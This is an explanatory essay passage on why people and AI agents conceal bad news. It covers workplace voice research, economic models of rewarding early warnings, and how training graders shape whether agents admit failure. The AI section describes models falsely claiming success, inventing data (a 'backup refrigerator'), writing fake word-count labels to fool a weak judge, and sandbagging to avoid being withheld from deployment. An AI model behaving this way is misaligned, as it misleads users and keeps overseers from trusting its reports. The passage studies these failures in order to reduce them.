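The relationship with leadership was stronger among shift managers whose general managers rated their performance highly. That would be discouraging if it also held for projects, because a manager whose project is failing is unlikely to be rated highly. However, the ratings may reflect who had spoken up. In *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up*, Burris (2012) found in a field study and two experiments that managers saw employees who spoke up in challenging ways as worse performers. The field study covered 281 restaurants, according to the Institute for Public Relations'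 *Upward Communication*, which defines challenging voice as speaking up to change accepted policies or practices.

Burris's result suggests that people who keep quiet may be judging their bosses correctly. It also fits the experience of the Ford engineers who questioned the DPS6 transmission.

Scrimpshire, Lensges and colleagues (2021), in *Can we talk?*, surveyed employees of a large healthcare organization across three weeks about withholding bad news from their supervisors. Their definition of withholding includes giving an account so vague that the worst details disappear, much as the state's project managers did. Employees who had a good relationship with their supervisor tended to feel empowered, and those who felt empowered withheld less. The relationship was stronger where bottom-line mentality, a preoccupation with results at the expense of everything else, was weaker.

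A supervisor who talks only about targets may therefore undo some of the benefit of a friendly manner. But people who already share everything with their supervisor may develop a better relationship as a result, and questionnaires given a few weeks apart can't easily rule that out.

### Why better-led hospital units recorded more errors

Amy Edmondson (1996) studied eight hospital units and found higher rates of detected drug errors in those whose members rated their nurse manager and their unit more highly, as Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* recounts. She had expected units with better leadership and working relationships to make fewer errors.

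Edmondson concluded that the detected rate depends at least on how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them. She argued that willingness may be the greater influence where errors have serious consequences. The units differed in how they treated mistakes. Harvard Magazine quotes a nurse in a punitive unit who said she "was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad". In the more open units, nurse managers discussed their own mistakes with their staff, and one nurse said she trusted her colleagues not to make her feel worse than she already did.

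Her explanation is plausible, but eight units is a very small sample. Well-regarded managers might also run the units with the sickest patients, where nurses give more drugs and so have more chances to make errors. The counts also did not depend entirely on nurses' candour, because investigators in the larger project that included her study visited the units at least daily to ask about errors and reviewed patients' records.

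Voluntary reports in hospitals can miss most errors. *Use of Chart and Record Reviews to Detect Medication Errors* cites a study at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston in which independent reviewers found 1,000 errors for every one that staff had reported. If staff report so few errors, a small increase in their willingness to report can double the count even though patient safety hasn't changed.

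Edmondson thought the effect was very local, depending on particular doctors and nurse managers in groups of perhaps four to 20 people. That could help explain why any candour at Ford's Thursday review did not spread to the transmission engineers.

### How to read a rise in red reports

Project colours are ambiguous in the same way. Suppose a company has 100 projects, of which 20 are in trouble with no agreed way to recover. Managers report 5 of these as red and hide the trouble in the other 15 by reporting them as green or yellow. A year after a new chief executive arrives, 15 projects are reported as red. The table gives three possible explanations for the increase, using invented numbers.

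| Situation | Projects in real trouble | Red charts | Red charts that show real trouble | Hidden trouble among the other charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new chief executive | 20 | 5 | 5 | 15 of 95 (16%) |
| After: managers are more candid | 20 | 15 | 15 | 5 of 85 (6%) |
| After: more projects are failing | 60 | 15 | 15 | 45 of 85 (53%) |
| After: managers add harmless reds to please him | 20 | 15 | 5 | 15 of 85 (18%) |

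The chief executive sees 15 red charts whichever explanation is right. To tell which one is, he has to learn how the projects that weren't marked red turn out. If few of them go badly, his managers have probably become more candid, but if many do, the managers are still hiding trouble and he shouldn't treat the red charts as a success.

The outcomes of the red projects are less informative, because a good response changes them. If he sends help to all 15 and 10 recover, managers may seem to have raised 10 false alarms, even though their reports made the rescues possible. A green project can be healthy in March and lose its main supplier in June, so the company also has to check what the manager knew when she chose the colour. A dated letter from the supplier would help settle that.

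Waiting for projects to finish can take years. It is quicker to have independent reviewers examine a random sample of green projects every quarter. Given what happened in the state agencies, the company should explain beforehand that it chooses projects at random, so that managers don't take a review as an accusation. The reviewers could also follow MIT Sloan Management Review's advice to ask people at several levels of a project about its status.

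### Whether trust causes honest reports

The surveys can't rule out that trust has no effect on honesty. A manager whose project is going well has nothing to hide, and she probably likes her boss, who has had no reason to get angry with her. Project success could therefore produce both trust and accurate reports.

A hypothetical example shows how misleading this could be. Suppose 100 projects are healthy and 100 are in trouble. On the healthy projects, 90 managers trust their executive, and all 100 report honestly. On the troubled projects, only 30 managers trust their executive, and 40 percent report honestly whether they trust the executive or not. Across all 200 projects, 102 of the 120 trusting managers are honest, or 85 percent, compared with 38 of the 80 distrustful managers, or 48 percent. Trust appears to make a large difference, although in this example it makes none. A researcher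 who compared only the managers of troubled projects would find that 40 percent were honest among both the trusting and the distrustful.

The link between good reporting and good results is open to the same doubt. For *The Linkage Between Reporting Quality and Performance in Information Systems Projects*, Iacovou, Smith and Thompson (2005) surveyed people who send status reports and, separately, people who receive them. In both surveys, better reporting went with better project outcomes. Surveying recipients was an improvement because it doesn't rely on senders to rate their own reporting. But an executive whose project has just succeeded may remember its reports as more accurate than they were, and a project that runs to plan is also easier to report on.

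Real problems in the police and fire project could similarly explain part of the cycle of distrust. The project had bought software designed for a single city or county, and some local offices lacked the equipment to run it. These problems gave auditors many questions to ask and managers reason to avoid answering, however politely either side behaved.

Self-reported measures add to the problem because an employee who is in a good mood or likes her manager may give favourable answers about his openness, how safe she feels and her own honesty. Detert and Burris acknowledged this weakness in their first restaurant study and designed the ten-month gap in the second partly to address it.

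Better questionnaires would help only a little. According to Psych Safety, a 2024 preprint by Liu and colleagues reviewed how researchers measure psychological safety and judged the three-question scale that Detert and Burris used to be the most rigorous. That scale appeared in only 5 of the 238 samples, so the judgement rests on few studies. A reliable scale also can't show whether people speak up because they feel safe or feel safe because they have spoken up without harm.

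In the experiments on software projects, every participant read about a project in trouble, so differences between healthy and troubled projects can't explain the results. The climate still affected what participants said they would report, so the relationship in the surveys is probably at least partly real. The size of the effect on real projects is uncertain. The closest evidence comes from the restaurant study that followed people over time, where the effect was small.

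## What economic theory says about rewarding an early warning

The surveys suggest that managers are more honest with superiors who treat them well, but they don't show what the superior gives up in return. Economists have studied this trade-off with simple mathematical models. In *Is no news bad news?*, Levitt and Snyder (1997) analysed a superior who wants a project manager both to work hard and to warn him early if the project is heading for failure. They found that once the superior acts on the warnings, he has to pay more to get hard work.

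### How the model works

Economists call the superior the principal and the manager the agent. Events happen in this order:

1. The superior announces what he will pay in each outcome.
2. The manager decides whether to work hard, which he can't observe.
3. She alone receives an early signal of how likely the project is to succeed. Hard work makes a good signal more likely but doesn't guarantee one.
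4. She reports the signal, truthfully or not.
5. The superior decides whether to stop the project.
6. If it continues, everyone sees whether it succeeds, and he pays her.

Both care only about money and effort, and neither minds risk. Her pay can't fall below a fixed minimum, so he can't deter her with large fines. The model leaves out angry reactions. The manager feared punishment in the opening section's inequality, but here she hides bad news only if she expects to earn more by doing so.

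Suppose the superior uses a warning only to prepare a fallback, such as a licence for another company's technology. The project still runs to its end, and the result is still evidence of how hard the subordinate worked, so he can base her pay on the result alone. Because her report doesn't affect her pay, she has no reason to lie, and he doesn't have to pay extra for the warning. Honest reporting becomes harder to secure when he uses the warning to act on the project itself.

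### An example with three kinds of project

This example uses invented numbers and simplifies the model to only three signals. A successful project earns the company $500,000 and a failed one loses it $500,000. For the manager, the time and strain of working hard are equivalent to losing $27,000. Her bonuses come on top of a salary and can't be negative.

| Early signal | Chance of success | Projects out of 10 if she works hard | Projects out of 10 if she coasts | Average result if the project continues |
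|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 10% | 2 | 6 | −$400,000 |
| Doubtful | 40% | 3 | 2 | −$100,000 |
| Good | 90% | 5 | 2 | +$400,000 |

If the superior lets every project run, her average chance of success is 59 percent when she works hard and 32 percent when she coasts. A bonus of $100,000 for success makes hard work worth $27,000 more to her, which just covers its cost. (Assume that she works hard and tells the truth whenever she would earn the same either way.)

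Now suppose he wants to stop the poor projects. A manager who keeps quiet about a poor project still has a 10 percent chance of the bonus, worth $10,000 on average. If he paid her nothing for a warning, she would call the project good to keep that chance. So he has to pay her $10,000 for bad news, to make up for the expected bonus she gives up by being honest. Levitt and Snyder show more generally that someone who gives an accurate warning should earn less than someone who succeeds but more than someone who predicts success and fails.

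Stopping the doubtful projects as well would avoid an average loss of $100,000 on each, but the boss would have to pay managers to report them. A manager with a doubtful project has a 40 percent chance of the bonus, so he has to pay her $40,000 to make up for what she loses on average by warning him. He has to pay the same to anyone with a poor project, who could otherwise call it doubtful. If the bonus stays the same, coasting then becomes attractive. A manager would earn $65,000 on average by working hard and $50,000 by coasting, and the $15,000 difference is less than the $27,000 that hard work costs her. To raise the difference to $27,000, he has to increase both the bonus and the payment for a warning by 80 percent.

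| What the superior does | Bonus for success | Payment for a warning that stops the project | Average pay per project | Average left for the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lets every project run | $100,000 | — | $59,000 | $31,000 |
| Stops only poor projects | $100,000 | $10,000 | $59,000 | $111,000 |
| Stops poor and doubtful projects | $180,000 | $72,000 | $117,000 | $83,000 |

Stopping the doubtful projects saves an average of $30,000 per project but adds $58,000 to the subordinate's pay. The superior does best if he promises in advance to let them continue, even though he expects to lose money on each one.

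The general formulas have the same structure:

bonus = cost of effort ÷ (average if she works − average if she coasts)

payment for a warning = cutoff × bonus

He stops a project if its chance of success is at or below the cutoff. Each average is the average chance of success, with every stopped project counted as if its chance equaled the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.4, the averages are 0.65 and 0.50, a difference of 0.15, so the bonus is $27,000 ÷ 0.15, or $180,000. A higher cutoff makes more projects count the same, which brings the averages closer together and raises the bonus.

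### Why acting on a warning destroys evidence

When the superior stops a project, he never learns how it would have turned out, which would have been his only evidence of the manager's effort. In the most expensive plan, he stops half of a hardworking manager's projects and eight in ten of a coasting manager's, and he has to treat all the stopped projects alike.

Levitt and Snyder expect milder interventions, such as extra resources or even a well-timed phone call, to have the same effect. After Ford's manufacturing engineers went to Oakville to fix the Edge, a successful launch was weaker evidence of how well Mark Fields had managed it.

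Simester and Zhang (2010), in *Why Are Bad Products So Hard to Kill?*, find the same conflict in product development. If a company rewards managers for ending a product that will sell badly, it weakens the reward for success. It must then pay a larger bonus for success or accept that some bad products will go ahead. Companies may therefore have chosen to accept some of the doomed projects that outsiders blame on cowardice or poor information.

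The company could also pay a flat salary. The manager in the example would then have no reason to hide anything, but she would also have no reason to work hard. The company would keep $80,000 per project by stopping every project that wasn't good, only slightly less than under the most expensive plan. Where effort matters less or early warnings are worth more, flat pay could easily be the better choice.

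### The superior's promise

The superior makes his promise before the manager starts work, when it encourages her effort. By the time she gives a warning, she has already made that effort, so keeping the promise only costs him money. Suppose he has promised to stop only poor projects, and she admits that hers is doubtful. Letting it run would cost him $140,000 on average, including her likely bonus, while stopping it would cost him the $10,000 payment for a warning. He is tempted to break his promise, which would save him $130,000 and cost her $30,000.

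If she expects this, she will call the project good. In this example her lie doesn't change his profit, because the doubtful projects run just as he promised. But he gets no warning about three projects in ten, so he can't prepare a fallback for them or send help. If he insists on truthful reports and can't commit himself in advance, he has to use the most expensive plan and ends up $28,000 worse off per project. Levitt and Snyder show that such a superior may prefer to give up on early warnings.

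The paper opens with a line attributed to the film producer Samuel Goldwyn, who asked his staff to tell him what was wrong with him and his studio "even if it means losing your job". Few bosses admit so openly that they may be tempted to punish people for bad news. The same temptation weakens an ordinary promise that nobody will suffer for reporting red, because the boss makes it while the charts are green and has to keep it when a project he championed turns out to be hopeless.

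He can make the promise more credible by giving up some of his power to break it. In the example, he could keep the payments at $100,000 and $10,000 and let the manager decide whether to stop. She would end the poor projects and continue the others, as he had wanted to promise. He could also move the team off site with its own budget, or take on so many projects that he has no time to interfere with any of them. All three also make it harder for him to step in when he should.

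Rahmani and Ramachandran (2021) studied a related choice for a client who pays an outside provider to develop solutions, which is whether to commit in advance or keep the freedom to stop at any time. Committing can work better because it gives the provider more reason to work hard early. This holds when the provider is highly capable and the client's cost of evaluating each solution is moderate.

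### Paying too much for bad news

A superior who rewards warnings generously could also get more of them than he wants. Suppose he pays $30,000 instead of $10,000 for news that a project is poor. A manager who works hard now earns $63,000 on average, or $36,000 after the cost of her effort, while one who doesn't work hard earns $44,000. She therefore chooses not to work hard, and he receives many truthful reports of failures that she could have prevented. If he pays more than $40,000, managers also falsely report doubtful projects as poor. Above $90,000, they would abandon good projects too.

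In *When and How to Reward Bad News*, Kuvalekar and Ravi (2018) model a researcher who divides his time between looking for proof that a project works and looking for a fatal flaw. Everyone sees what he finds, so the reward affects where he looks and not whether he tells the truth. They conclude that his employer should pay either nothing for finding a fatal flaw or as much as for success. With a smaller reward, he would rather keep his job, so he looks for flaws only as much as he needs to avoid being fired.

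The reward can also make sense for a promising project but not for a weak one, because the employer probably won't have to pay it if the project is promising. A company that rewards bad news only on its riskiest projects may therefore be choosing the wrong projects. But Kuvalekar and Ravi don't consider invented bad news or sabotage, and equal rewards would presumably make both more tempting.

False alarms matter less when warnings are easy to check. A supplier's letter can confirm that a component is late, but nobody can easily confirm a manager's feeling that a new design won't work.

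### Rewarding the date of the report

A superior can try to avoid rewarding failure itself by paying for prompt reports of it. Mayer (2022), in *Financing breakthroughs under failure risk*, finds that the best contract starts with a period of unconditional funding and no reward for disclosing a failure. After that, it rewards disclosure, but the reward shrinks with time. Madsen (2022), in *Designing Deadlines*, studies an expert who advises a company on when to end a project but wants to prolong his job. The best contract in that case combines a deadline with payments that decline as it approaches.

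The Becker Friedman Institute describes a talk in which Madsen put figures on a similar case. A consultant paid by the hour looks for ways to cut a company's costs, and only he knows when there are none left to find. The figures show what the arrangement is worth to the company:

- Without any special incentives, it is worth $1.5 million.
- A payment of $5.9 million whenever the work ends makes the consultant honest, but the company loses $2.2 million.
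- A deadline, with a payment for stopping early that is proportional to the months remaining, brings the value back to $1.5 million.
- A 20-month limit that starts again after every major improvement, combined with a payment for stopping, raises it to $1.8 million.

The gain from the best contract is modest, and Madsen warned that the figures leave out the work of designing it. The comparison also shows that a reward for honesty can be worse than none. The main objection to rewarding early reports is that the earliest are the least certain. A manager who expects a larger payment in March than in June may give up in March on a project she could have saved. The superior also needs to know when the trouble began, or the manager can present an old problem as a new one.

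Li (2026), in *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings*, identifies conditions under which someone who discovers that a project is of low quality has no incentive to hide it, so the employer can stop the project at no extra cost. Li's contract pays only for success, whereas Madsen's consultant earns fees for as long as the work continues. This suggests that a company should first look at what people lose when a project ends. If a manager keeps her team, salary and standing, the company may not need to pay her much for the warning.

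### Judging effort on separate evidence

The trade-off would disappear if the superior could observe effort directly, and even partial evidence of effort helps. He could ask an experienced colleague to examine the design work and test records of a project he has stopped, and base the manager's appraisal on the colleague's findings. She would then lose less by being honest, and coasting would be riskier.

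This works well where checking is easy, as with a bank teller. Levitt and Snyder think it works much less well for research or for a chief executive's decisions, where someone can look busy without achieving anything. Scrutiny can also turn quickly into hostility, as it did in the state agencies that Keil and colleagues studied. An independent auditor solves part of the problem, because he isn't responsible for the trouble and has no reason to hide it. But if he later finds that he missed something, he has the same incentive to keep quiet as anyone else.

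In a mathematically neater solution, the superior stops nearly all the bad projects but lets a few run at random, and pays an enormous bonus if one succeeds. In theory, this comes as close as he likes to the ideal result, but he would have to explain why he was spending $500,000 on a project that everyone expected to fail.

### Penalizing late discovery

A superior can increase the penalty for silence instead of paying more for a warning. Levitt and Snyder note that honour codes often punish people less if they come forward, and that courts usually give shorter sentences after a guilty plea. They also describe Kaplow and Shavell's 1994 analysis of law enforcement, which showed that the right mix of penalties for self-reported violations and for those inspectors find can persuade companies to report. Denmark's aviation law similarly combined immunity for prompt reports with penalties for silence.

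Penalizing managers more for hiding trouble than for reporting it can encourage early warnings without rewarding failure, so it costs less than a bonus. It works only if there is a real chance that someone will find the trouble, and if the organization can distinguish a manager who hid a problem from one who never noticed it. That distinction raises the same difficulty as just culture over who decides what deserves punishment. The penalty should also rise gradually with delay, so that even a manager who has already waited two months does better by reporting today than next week.

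Penalties for silence can also distort other reports. Marinovic and Varas (2016) find in *No news is good news* that when companies risk lawsuits for withholding bad news, they also volunteer less good news, although strict law may still be an efficient way to get information to investors. Similarly, a project manager who fears later blame could mark everything yellow.

### Repeated setbacks

In Levitt and Snyder's model, the manager reports only once, but real projects can go wrong many times. *Setbacks, Shutdowns, and Overruns* (Feng, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) studies a contractor who can run into any number of setbacks through no fault of his own. Only he sees them, so he can stop working and blame an invented setback, or put off reporting a real one while he spends the sponsor's money on himself.

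Suppose a project takes ten months without interruption, and any setback sends the person running it back to the start. In the 2022 working version of the paper, Feng and colleagues show that the sponsor should give him a budget of time, say 24 months, and a larger reward for finishing early. For the first 14 months she asks no questions. After that he has to report setbacks, and each report leads to a lottery. If he reports a setback with four months left, she resets the clock to ten months with a probability of 40 percent, and otherwise cancels the project and pays him nothing.

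After reporting a setback, the worker still has four months on average, so he gains no time by inventing one. If the manager always granted an extension, he could report setbacks indefinitely without working, but if she never granted one, he would hide a late setback and coast until the deadline.

The lottery's familiar weakness is that the sponsor will not want to cancel when the time comes, because an honest contractor's project is still worth finishing. If she can't commit to the odds, she should give him more time at the start, so that he is more likely to finish before the lotteries begin. Few bosses could defend a lottery to their staff anyway. The quiet period is more practical and resembles Mayer's unconditional funding, but it suits a sponsor who can do nothing useful with early news. A superior who could send help would lose 14 months in which to send it.

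### Help, reputation and onlookers

In the example, the effect of help depends on which projects it can save. Suppose extra engineers raise a doubtful project's chance of success from 40 to 70 percent but can't save a poor one. The manager now gains by admitting that her project is doubtful, and the superior doesn't have to pay her for the news. The bonus needed for hard work also falls, from $100,000 to $90,000, because hard work turns some poor projects into ones that the engineers can save. If the engineers could raise poor projects to 70 percent as well, hard work would make little difference to the chance of success, so the bonus would have to rise to $450,000. Managers of good projects may also exaggerate their troubles if extra engineers would improve their chances further.

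The models also assume that the manager knows how her superior will respond to each report, but Ford's executives did not yet know how Mulally would respond. Sun (2024) comes closer to describing a continuing relationship. Its evaluator sees good and bad news over time and decides whether to fire someone who can hide the bad news at some loss to themselves. However, the uncertainty in that model is about the person reporting, not the evaluator.

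Reputation could solve much of the commitment problem. A superior who saves $130,000 by breaking his promise once may hear nothing about doubtful projects for years. If fourteen other managers are watching, he risks losing their warnings too, so a promise made in front of them is more believable than one made in private. This assumes the onlookers can tell a broken promise from a justified decision. If he stops a plainly hopeless project, some may still conclude that he punished the manager for being honest.

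## How graders treat an AI agent's first admission of failure

In the economic models, a manager compares what she earns by warning her superior with what she earns by keeping quiet. Companies that train AI agents set up a similar comparison, sometimes unintentionally. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and then reports what it did. If an agent can't fix a piece of software it was asked to repair, it may say so, or it may report that the repair is finished. The scores that such reports received during training partly determine which it tends to do.

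### How a score changes behaviour

In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts a task and a grader gives the result a numerical score, called the reward. The grader may be a program that runs tests, another AI model or a person. In one common method, the agent makes several separate attempts at the same task, and the training program compares each reward with the group's average. It then adjusts the model to make the agent's behavior in the above-average attempts slightly more likely and its behavior in the below-average ones slightly less likely, and over many thousands of tasks these small changes add up to habits.

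Take a task at which the agent has failed. Suppose a false claim of success scores 1 if the grader misses it and −0.5 if the grader catches it, which happens 30 percent of the time. (These numbers are invented, like the others in the worked examples below.) On average, the false claim is worth

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−0.5) = 0.55

If an agent makes false claims of success in seven of eight attempts, and those claims score about 0.55 on average, the effect of training depends on how the grader scores the one admission of failure. An admission that scores 0 is about 0.48 below the group's average, so training makes admissions rarer. If it scores 0.7, it is about 0.13 above the average, and training makes admissions more common.

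The developer can also change the result by catching more false claims:

| Chance of catching a false claim | Average score of a false claim | Admission that scores 0 | Admission that scores 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.85 | 0.74 below average | 0.13 below average |
| 30% | 0.55 | 0.48 below average | 0.13 above average |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.22 below average | 0.39 above average |
| 70% | −0.05 | 0.04 above average | 0.66 above average |

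If the grader catches more than two thirds of false claims, the agent does better by admitting failure, even when the admission scores zero. If the grader catches only a tenth, a score of 0.7 for admitting failure is too low to make honesty the better choice. The detection rate plays the same role here as s, the chance that concealed trouble surfaces, in the opening section's inequality.

False claims average 0.55, but each one scores either 1 or −0.5, so a group's average depends a good deal on luck. If the grader catches only one of the seven false claims, they average 0.79, and an admission that scores 0.7 falls below the group's average. The grader catches one or none in about a third of such groups, and in those groups training discourages the honesty that the developer meant to reward. Scoring admissions at 0.7 favors honesty only when the results are averaged over many groups.

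### When the score is too generous

A developer who scores every admission 0.9 to be safe may discourage correct claims of success, because agents often don't know whether they have failed. Suppose an agent has written a repair that has a 70 percent chance of working. If it claims success, its expected score is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.865, which is less than 0.9. Training would push it towards reporting failure, and the user might throw away software that probably works. If admissions scored 0.7 instead, claiming success would have the higher expected score whenever the repair was more than one third likely to work, rather than more than 78 percent likely.

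A high score for admitting failure can also encourage an agent to give up without trying. Suppose success scores 1, the developer subtracts 0.05 for the computing time of a serious attempt, and the agent always reports honestly. If an admission scores 0.7, trying is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 17 percent. If it scores 0.9, the chance has to be above 50 percent, so the agent would learn to abandon many tasks that it could have finished. Levitt and Snyder found the same conflict between candour and effort for managers.

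### First in a task, and first in training

An agent's first admission of failure can be the moment within a task when it first says that something is wrong. An agent that works for hours might discover at the twentieth step that a database it needs is missing. If it says so at once, the user can supply the database. But many graders judge only the final result, and in the simplest form of training, every step of the attempt gets that result's score. If the attempt fails, training discourages the early warning along with everything else the agent did. To encourage the warning, the developer has to score it separately or build a training environment that responds to it, for example by providing the database.

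"First admission" can also mean the rare admissions that an agent makes early in training, before it has settled habits. Suppose it admits failure in 2 percent of its failed attempts. About 15 percent of groups of eight failed attempts then contain at least one admission. If graders score these admissions 0, they become rarer. Once the rate falls to 0.5 percent, only about 4 percent of groups contain one, and a developer who then raises the score to 0.7 has very few admissions to reward. A manager whose staff all expect punishment likewise has few admissions to reward.

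The idea that low scores can suppress admissions before they become common is an inference from how the method works, not an experimental finding. The effect may matter little in practice, because developers can show a model written examples of good admissions before reinforcement learning begins, and a habit of admitting failure on one kind of task may carry over to others. Researchers could test the idea by raising the score for admissions at different points in training and measuring how quickly the rate of admissions recovers.

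### All-or-nothing scoring

The simplest grading design gives 1 for a correct result and 0 for everything else. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues prove that declining to answer is never the best choice under any such scheme. "I don't know" always scores 0. Some answer must be correct, so at least one possible answer has some chance of scoring 1, and giving it has a higher expected score than abstaining. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a blind guess scores 0.25 on average.

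Kalai and colleagues also checked whether influential evaluations (standard tests that developers use to compare models) give credit for indicating uncertainty. On the leaderboards they examined, only WildBench did, and the credit was minimal. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited evaluations that give none, including SWE-bench, in which an agent has to fix problems in real software. These evaluations only measure finished models, but a developer who wants a high score has a reason to train with the same kind of grading.

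The argument applies to agents, but all-or-nothing scoring rewards lying only if the grader misses some false claims. If the grader always notices when a repair has failed, a false claim and an admission both score 0, so the agent has no incentive to lie or to be honest. In the example above, with no penalty for being caught, a false claim scores 0.7 on average and an admission scores 0.

Graders seem to miss errors often enough to matter. Many evaluations use another language model as the judge, and Kalai and colleagues cite research in which such judges marked long, incorrect answers to mathematical problems as correct. A judge that rewards length and confidence will also score a detailed account of a repair that never happened above a one-line admission of failure.

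A developer could keep the score for admissions at 0 and penalize false claims more heavily. If the grader catches 30 percent of false claims, the penalty must exceed 2.33 for an admission to score better on average. But the penalty would also apply to an agent that honestly believed its repair worked, and to one whose correct work the grader misjudged. A cautious developer may therefore prefer to give admissions a score above 0.

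An advantage of all-or-nothing scoring is that it never rewards giving up. An agent with a 5 percent chance of solving a hard problem will keep trying, which may be the right behaviour for a mathematician with a checker that catches every mistake.

### Rewarding an agent for admitting that a task can't be done

OpenAI tried to reward admissions without encouraging its model to give up on feasible work. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a document in which the company describes the model's training and safety tests, it gave the model tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for honestly admitting that it couldn't complete them. It concentrated on three situations in which earlier models had often been deceptive:

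- In coding tasks, the agent lacked something essential, such as network access, or the task was far too large.
- In tasks that needed a tool such as a web browser, OpenAI disabled the tool or made it return error codes. Earlier models had invented information when this happened.
- In some requests, OpenAI removed a necessary input. A user might ask about an image that wasn't there.

When developers plant an obstacle that makes a task impossible, they know that an admission of failure is true and any claim of success is false. The grader can therefore score the admission highly and catch every false claim on these tasks, while still giving no credit to an agent that gives up on an ordinary task.

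We can use the numbers from the earlier example to estimate how much this helps. Suppose an admission scores 1 on a planted task and 0 on an ordinary one, and that among failed tasks the agent can't tell apart, a share r are planted. An admission then scores r on average. A false claim scores −0.5 on the planted tasks and averages 0.55 on the rest, so its overall average is 0.55 − 1.05r. Admitting failure scores better once r exceeds about 27 percent. If the agent can tell which tasks are planted, however, it scores highest by admitting failure on those and making false claims on the others.

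OpenAI compared GPT-5's reasoning version with o3, an earlier reasoning model:

| Test | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive responses to coding tasks with an obstacle | 17% | 47% |
| Deceptive responses when browsing tools were broken | 11% | 61% |
| Deceptive responses to questions about a missing image | 9% | 87% |
| Unanswerable questions that the model declined to answer | 53% | 44% |

The first three tests closely resemble the training. The last, AbstentionBench, comes from other researchers and includes questions with false premises. The improvement on that test was much smaller, and GPT-5 still failed to decline almost half the time. This suggests the model learned to admit particular kinds of failure better than failure in general.

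OpenAI also used an automated monitor to check conversations representative of real use. It examined the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers, and flagged deception in about 4.8 percent of o3's responses and 2.1 percent of GPT-5's. On an internal set of test conversations, 81 percent of the monitor's flags were correct. That share is probably lower in ordinary use, where deception is rarer, so the comparison between the two models is more reliable than the absolute rates.

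GPT-5 differed from o3 in many ways besides the reward, so the comparison doesn't isolate the reward's effect. For example, a more capable model may have fewer failures to hide. To separate these causes, OpenAI would have to train two otherwise identical models and reward admissions in only one.

The training also did not prevent false reports in other situations. In a test described in Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, the model had to report a refrigerator's temperature. It invented a "backup refrigerator" and a temperature for it. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, found that o3 was almost always honest in this test, although it was more deceptive in others. A single test can therefore rank two models in the wrong order.

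OpenAI kept its deception tests for later models and, for GPT-5.4 Thinking, added two behaviours it had discovered in GPT-5.1: asking users for unnecessary confirmations and using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. A developer can plant only the kinds of failure it already knows about, so the list is likely to keep growing.

### Confessions that don't affect the task score

A different design leaves the scoring of the task unchanged but asks the agent to follow its main answer with a confession, which lists what a good answer should have achieved and states whether the agent's answer achieved it. The grader rewards the confession only for honesty. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare this to an "anonymous tip line" on which the agent can report itself, collect a reward for doing so, and still keep whatever it earned by cheating.

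Barak and colleagues, who work on confessions at OpenAI, argue that even a model able to deceive both graders may do better to confess to the second, because honesty is easier than an elaborate lie. They imagine a coding problem on which a genuine solution has a 10 percent chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50 percent chance, so the model gains more by using the trick. When it then has to confess, it could deceive the judge half the time again, or it could show how the trick worked. An honest confession earns more reward as long as the judge accepts such confessions more than half the time. Checking one specific fault that the model points out is easier than searching a whole answer for faults.

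The main evidence comes from an experiment with a deliberately weak judge that was bad at counting. Users asked for texts in which each sentence had a set number of words, for instance 12 and 18 in turn. During training, the model learned to write "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge became less accurate at noticing when answers broke the rule. The same weak model also judged the confessions, yet these became more accurate during training, eventually reaching almost 100 percent. In one confession, the model stated that it had not complied and mentioned the false labels.

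The experiment supports the claim that a judge too weak to grade the work can still grade a confession. But a wrong word count is very easy to confess, because it takes one sentence and nobody can dispute it. An agent that has chosen a subtly unsuitable statistical method may find its fault harder to explain to a weak judge.

Barak and colleagues then tested a model from a newer training run on several kinds of bad behaviour that differed from its training tasks. They sorted its confessions into five categories, with a clear statement that the behaviour had made the answer fail at one end and a denial that it had happened at the other. When the model had misbehaved, training made clear statements considerably more common and vague uncertainty less common. When it had behaved well, training changed little, since the untrained model's confessions already mostly said so or didn't raise the subject.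 The model therefore doesn't seem to have improved by learning to confess to everything.

Results appeared to get worse on one test, which measured sandbagging, or doing badly on purpose. The model learned from its instructions that the developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50 percent, and it sometimes gave wrong answers to stay below that limit. After training, more confessions fell short of a full admission. Barak and colleagues found that in most of these, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explicitly say why. They call such cases borderline, which seems a little generous, because the motive is what a developer most needs to know. Similarly, a project manager who reports that a component is late, but not that she delayed it to protect another project, has told her superior only part of the truth.

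The design also leaves the incentives for the main answer unchanged. Suppose an honest confession scores 1 and a false denial fools the judge half the time. With the task scores from the first example, the agent can expect the following:

| What the agent does after failing | Task score | Confession score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims success, then confesses | 0.55 | 1 | 1.55 |
| Claims success, then denies it in the confession | 0.55 | 0.5 | 1.05 |
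| Admits failure in both | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |

The model gets the most reward if it lies to the user and confesses to the developer. The confession doesn't help a user who reads only the main answer. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that confessions report misbehaviour after it happens but don't prevent it.

A developer may then want to use the confession to correct the task score, since it shows which answers were false. If each confessed false claim scored −0.5, the total for claiming success and then confessing would drop from 1.55 to 0.5. Denying would still score 1.05, so training would teach the model to deny. Confessions therefore stay useful in training only if the developer doesn't use them to lower the task score.

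Models also confessed less reliably when they had broken a rule out of confusion. A fixed list of objectives may miss problems that nobody thought to ask about. In a preliminary comparison, a monitor that read confessions often did worse than one that read the chain of thought, although confessions sometimes helped. Some of those tests measured whether a hint had influenced the model, which isn't really something to confess.

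The confession judge can grade a confession without the correct answer to the task. Developers can therefore ask for confessions throughout ordinary training, on tasks where nobody has planted an obstacle. This makes it harder for a model to learn to be honest only on special test tasks.

### What developers measured in 2026

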